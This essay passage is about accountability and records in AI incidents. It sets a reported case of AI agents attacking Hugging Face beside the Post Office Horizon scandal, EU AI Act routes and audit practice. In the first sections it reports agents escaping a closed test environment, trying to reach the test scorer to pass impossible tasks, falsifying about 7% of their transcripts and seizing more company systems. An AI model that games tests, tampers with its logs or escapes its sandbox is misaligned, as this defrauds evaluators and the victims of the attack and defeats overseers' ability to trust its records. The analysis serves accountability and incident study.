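A hash held by an outside witness can show whether anybody changed a record after the system wrote it. Wijk and colleagues instead had to look for signs of tampering in the records themselves. They found no evidence that OpenAI had edited the transcripts, and OpenAI assured them that it had not. They also found agents trying to change or delete messages on the board but saw no attempt succeed.

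The transcripts were less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had made false entries in about 7% of them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read logs other than the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. A company can prevent this kind of doubt by naming the log behind each claim about integrity and letting an outsider compare the two versions.

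The false entries that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise, which is mildly reassuring. Careful falsifications would have been harder to find, and the search missed at least one transcript that the investigators already knew contained a false entry. The 7% figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all tampering.

Records held by somebody else offer a better test of the transcripts. Any request to Hugging Face that appears in a transcript should also appear in Hugging Face's platform log, which the agents' efforts to falsify the transcript wouldn't have changed. The two companies made a small comparison of this kind on 20 July, when they matched credentials. A systematic comparison would show how far the transcripts can be trusted for the part of the incident that matters most to the victim.

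### Stating what remains unknown

The reconstructions differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to get a passing score without solving them.

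Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence on this point because they had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face worked mostly from the agents' actions. Written reasoning can leave things out, and AI analysts chose most of the passages that the investigators read. But it shows that the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, which nobody could have worked out from the commands alone. OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

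A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suspect some outside process shut the agents down. The agents that coordinated the attack were among those that stopped, so knowing the cause would help show whether the attack was fading by itself or would have gone further.

Investigators need to take particular care when they report finding no evidence of something. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs under review doesn't establish that nothing left the company. Investigators should say which records they searched and how likely the search was to find the evidence if it existed. "We searched all 1,300 transcripts, but the search is known to miss some cases" is more useful than "we found no evidence".

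A good report also makes clear that its findings may change. On 16 July Hugging Face reported that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, and it was still assessing the effect on customers. By 27 July it reported that the intruder had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Dubach thinks Hugging Face was right to be cautious in its first notice, given the evidence at the time. If it had waited for certainty, its users would have lost eleven days in which to change their passwords, and OpenAI would have had no public account to compare with its own.

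### What better records would have changed

Better records would have saved the investigators much work. If the transcripts had included a time for each action, the investigators would not have had to estimate times. If each message had carried an identifier for the run that wrote it, they could have traced it without searching millions of tokens for matching text. A complete list of runs and the services each had contacted would have given them the right transcripts on their first visit instead of their third, 17 days later.

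Such a list might also have helped OpenAI recognise its own part sooner. The test environment was supposed to be closed to the internet, so any traffic from it to Hugging Face should have stood out. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it could have searched for such traffic and found the connection three days sooner than it did. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but agents were still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July they took control of more of the company's systems. Stopping the tests on the 17th might have prevented that.

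One underlying cause was a set of tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 of them among ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task had the strongest reason to look for a way round it. A routine check of test results for tasks that every model fails, like the one that exposed the faults in the airline benchmark, could have identified them before July.

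More detailed logs would probably not have changed the decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, because the responders already knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI says that after the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

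## When records lead to accountability

An organisation can fully reconstruct an incident without having to answer to anyone for it. Nian and colleagues consider accountability achievable once an auditor can reach a verdict from the records. Political scientists often require more. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

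Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only volunteering information. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman may only be able to expose waste, leaving parliament to put pressure on the minister. Transparency alone isn't accountability, because a company can publish all its logs without anyone in particular examining them.

| Step | What a record can supply | What it can't supply |
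|---|---|---|
| The actor explains its conduct | The actions, approvals and settings, in order | The duty to explain; reasons that nobody wrote down |
| The forum asks questions | Material for questions, and a check on the answers | Access, expertise and the power to summon people |
| The forum passes judgement | Facts to compare with a rule | The rule, and somebody entitled to apply it |
| The actor may face consequences | Evidence for a penalty or an appeal | The power to fine, dismiss, compensate or acquit |

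An AI agent can't be the accountable actor. The furniture shop can switch off its refund agent, but the agent can't repay the money or owe anyone damages. So the records have to lead to a person or an organisation, such as whoever set the refund limit, approved the payment or supplied the document tool.

Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping under William I, who in 1085 required England's property holders to give a count of what they owned. People now use the word mostly for the reverse, when citizens question those in authority. Under the UK Post Office's Horizon system, branches had to account to head office every few weeks, much as property holders had to account to the king. A court did not examine head office's side of the records for almost twenty years.

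### What the Horizon records contained

In 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu that the subpostmasters who run local branches had to use. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the difference. The software had no function for disputing a figure, and when subpostmasters challenged a shortfall through the helpline, the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt. Some subpostmasters borrowed money to pay. Others falsified their accounts so that the branch could keep trading, which was an offence, although the losses they were covering may never have existed.

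The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) gives an estimate of 736 between 2000 and 2014. The public inquiry later put the total at about 1,000 people prosecuted, of whom only 50 to 60 were not convicted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 went to prison.

In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on a claim by about 580 subpostmasters. He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. His judgment, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), shows that good records existed throughout.

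| Record | Contents | Holder | Use in disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit data | Every keystroke at the branch, in a store designed to prevent changes | Fujitsu | The Post Office didn't consult it before deciding who was at fault |
| Management data | Reports on branch transactions | The Post Office | The Post Office relied on these |
| Fault reports and error logs | Complaints that Fujitsu had investigated, and known bugs | Fujitsu | No known disclosure before the 2019 litigation |

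The management data and the audit data disagreed about a £76.09 bill payment made at the Lepton branch in October 2012. According to the management data, the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. He paid the Post Office the £76.09, but denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster hadn't reversed anything. Fraser observed that if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing the reversal, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't entitled to and nobody would have known.

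The management data had other weaknesses. Its timestamps differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. In 2011, a review by the accountants Ernst & Young found that some users could change the reports that auditors might rely on, with no documented request, test or approval.

### How the prosecutions succeeded

From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. An accused subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, and most of it was in Fujitsu's fault reports and error logs. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), which decided 42 people's appeals, states that, as far as the judges knew, the Post Office had disclosed no such document in any of their prosecutions.

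Some defendants asked for the audit data. When Seema Misra's lawyers requested Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost because the contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year. A disclosure officer also marked an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the system. Misra's side had supplied the article, so she lost nothing, but the officer's reasoning contradicted a prosecutor's duty to disclose whatever might help the accused. A jury convicted Misra in October 2010. A senior Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped the case would dissuade others from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

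In later cases the Post Office used statements from Jenkins, who wrote that he fully believed Horizon recorded data accurately. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had known of at least two bugs and mentioned neither. Clarke said convicted people were entitled to be told. The appellants' lawyers first saw his advice in November 2020.

### Who could open the records

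The Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon. Fujitsu charged for audit data above a yearly allowance, and the sums discussed at the trial were in the hundreds of pounds per request. If each of the 736 prosecutions had needed ten requests at £500, the total would have been about £3.7 million. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that the Post Office paid one law firm £86 million to represent it at the public inquiry.

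Fraser accepted that nobody needed to open the audit store for every routine correction, but he could think of "no sensible reason" not to open it when a subpostmaster disputed the facts. The Post Office decided whether to look, even though it was also the accuser and the prosecutor and stood to collect the money. The subpostmaster had the strongest reason to want the record but no right to open it.

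Horizon therefore had much of what a builder would ask for, including full capture at the counter, write-once storage and an independent holder, but innocent people still went to prison. A fair system also has to give the accused access to the records, at the accuser's expense. If the furniture shop suspects staff member 12 of typing 2,400 dollars, it should have to produce the agent's original request before it disciplines anyone, and staff member 12 should be able to obtain that record without the shop's consent.

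The audit data alone wouldn't have settled every case. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that these would look like the subpostmaster's own. An investigator also needed the records of Fujitsu's access and of known bugs. Even the High Court didn't get all of those in time, because Fujitsu handed over another 5,000 error logs in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

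Shortly before Fraser gave his judgment on Horizon, the Post Office settled the claim for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 of the 42 convictions, finding both that fair trials had been impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to the public conscience. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. Holding the people who ran the system to account is taking far longer. Computer Weekly reports that by May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. Police hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but warned that it could take up to five years longer without nearly twice as many investigators.

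### Legal routes to AI records

Under the EU's AI Act, outsiders get access to the records of a high-risk system mainly through a regulator. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and add to it later.

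The same article also protects the evidence. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack low on the list, and the patient dies. The provider has to investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. The article doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer, so it could retrain the model the same day. The duty also falls only on the provider, so it doesn't directly stop a hospital or a dispatch centre from changing its own settings. An authority that wants to examine the unaltered system therefore has to ask for a copy at once.

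Article 21 also lets an authority demand the logs a provider controls, and Article 85 lets anyone complain to the authority. Under Article 86, people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation, but they have no right to the log behind the decision. As in the Horizon cases, the people affected depend on someone else deciding to look, but here it is a public body with no money at stake. The scheme will do little until the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, from December 2027. It also doesn't cover most incidents like the one in which OpenAI took weeks to warn Australia's Medicare agency.

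An incident report depends on the provider noticing harm and admitting a connection to it. Annual audits take place whether or not anyone has reported harm. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of the AI developers it covers, every year from 2028. An auditor could examine a sample of runs that nobody has complained about, or could just confirm that the company has written policies. The usefulness of the first reports will depend on which of these the auditor did and who chose any sample.

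The third route to accountability is through the courts. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other, as news publishers did with ChatGPT's logs after a judge had ordered OpenAI to preserve them. Individuals can rarely afford to litigate as a newspaper can, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for them to obtain records. Once a claimant has shown that a claim for injury or property damage is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the Horizon cases, the courts presumed that the computer system had worked properly, so the Post Office benefited when records were not disclosed.

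### Invited and statutory investigators

OpenAI invited outside investigators to examine the Hugging Face attack, on terms that let OpenAI limit the investigation's scope and remove non-public information from the report. In an air accident investigation, by contrast, the NTSB can compel companies to produce documents and witnesses, and it decides what to ask and what to publish.

The NTSB depends on companies' expertise, so it makes them parties to the investigation, under its rules. After the door plug accident, Boeing gave journalists information about the investigation without permission. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its evidence in response and announced that it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing. An invited investigator has no such powers. If METR had offended OpenAI, OpenAI could have ended the visit and invited somebody else the next time.

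There is still a good case for inviting outside investigators. In July 2026 no statutory investigator for AI incidents had the power to read the agents' reasoning, so without an invitation probably no outsider would have read it. A company can invite people who already know how such models behave. It may also show them unreleased work that its lawyers would fight to keep from a regulator, and it can extend the terms quickly, as OpenAI did when it asked the investigators back twice.

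Speed is a weaker argument than it seems, because the NTSB published preliminary findings on the door plug, including the missing bolts, within five weeks of the accident. Its final report took about 17 months, while METR and Redwood published 44 days after the attack ended.

In 2012 the Post Office appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight, who concluded that its Horizon system could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. The Post Office ended the firm's engagement in 2015 and went on defending the system in court. Like Second Sight, the government's later inquiry began without legal powers to compel evidence. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* describes how Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, refused to take part because he thought it would let the government brush the matter under the carpet. His refusal helped turn it into a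 statutory inquiry with those powers.

That inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined about 2.3 million pages, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*. It can't decide whether anyone committed a crime. Even with its legal powers, the inquiry didn't publish its first volume until July 2025, more than three years after the hearings began. The chairman left the question of fault to a later volume, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

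In Bovens' terms, the NTSB is an incomplete forum too. It can question and judge, but it can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and US law bars lawyers from using its reports in claims for damages. The FAA and the courts impose the consequences. One advantage of this division is that people may speak more freely to a body that can't punish them. AI has had neither an equivalent investigator nor equivalent bodies to impose consequences. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms.

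### Ritual audits and unreadable records

Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits easily become rituals. Checking that an organisation has a procedure is much easier than judging whether it does its work well, so auditors come to focus on procedures. The organisation then learns to produce what auditors look for, and people are reassured by an audit that has tested very little.

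The Horizon prosecutions support his point. Most of them began when Post Office auditors visited a branch, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. The auditors may have counted the cash correctly, but nobody was checking whether Horizon's figure was right.

A more recent New York City law requires employers to publish an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to judge whether their tool is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

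Power's criticism is best read as a warning about incentives, which can be changed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the actual level. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Factory emissions are easier to re-measure than an AI company's conduct, but a second auditor can re-read a sample of transcripts, and a regulator can assign auditors to companies.

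Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without Knowing* that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and that an organisation can hide things by releasing too much. Transparency can also push the work of oversight onto people who lack the time or power to do it. The 70,000 messages from the Hugging Face attack would have been of little use to most of the people whose data was at risk.

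Fraser acknowledged that some subpostmasters wouldn't immediately understand the audit data, but he didn't accept that as a reason to leave it unread. They needed somebody who could read it for them, and in 2019 they had an expert witness, Jason Coyne, who worked through Fujitsu's fault reports one incident at a time. The Post Office's expert started from the system's overall reliability and reached conclusions much more favourable to it, which Fraser rejected. Experts can disagree about the same documents. A forum that can cross-examine them has some means of choosing between them, which publishing the documents would not have provided.

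### Blame, candour and silence

Records can also shift blame onto whoever was operating the machine. Madeleine Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. One Horizon bug, named after the Dalmellington branch, went undiscovered for five years and put one branch's accounts out by about £25,000. At the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that it was human error. Coyne answered that it was a defect which "made it look like a human error".

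An agent's log can easily have the same bias if it shows that staff member 12 clicked "approve" but not what was on the screen. The remedy is a fuller record. Keeping less would not protect the worker, since the employer would still know who had been on shift.

People may also be less frank if their words can be used against them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, because many hesitated to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintended violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

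Denmark went further in 2001, with a law that made such reports confidential and free of punishment. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, said reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The law probably brought hidden incidents to light, since flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous. But the law also made it an offence not to report, and there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show how much of the rise was due to the protection.

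For AI incidents, this evidence supports protecting what people volunteer, such as an engineer's admission that she dismissed an alert, but not withholding the log of what the agent did. The harness records tool calls whether or not anyone feels safe speaking up, so withholding the log deprives victims of information without making anyone more candid.

The hardest objection to answer is that organisations will create fewer records if outsiders can use them. In 2010 a Post Office manager considering an independent review of Horizon warned colleagues that they would have to disclose any investigation in court. The Post Office didn't appoint Second Sight until almost two years later. In 2013, on Clarke's advice, the Post Office began weekly calls to collect reports of Horizon's faults. Clarke soon heard that somebody had ordered the minutes destroyed, and that staff had been told they needn't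 disclose unminuted discussions. He replied that this was wrong in law, and that destroying such material could amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

A US court can tell a jury to assume that deliberately destroyed electronic records were unfavourable to whoever destroyed them. The law is less able to deal with a meeting that nobody minutes, or a company that leaves the recording of message content switched off in its agents' logs, because a party can't destroy or withhold a record it never made. Regulation can at least address the gap in agents' logs, though it can't make executives write down their doubts. A law can require a harness to record its tool calls, and an inspector can run a test task to check that it does.
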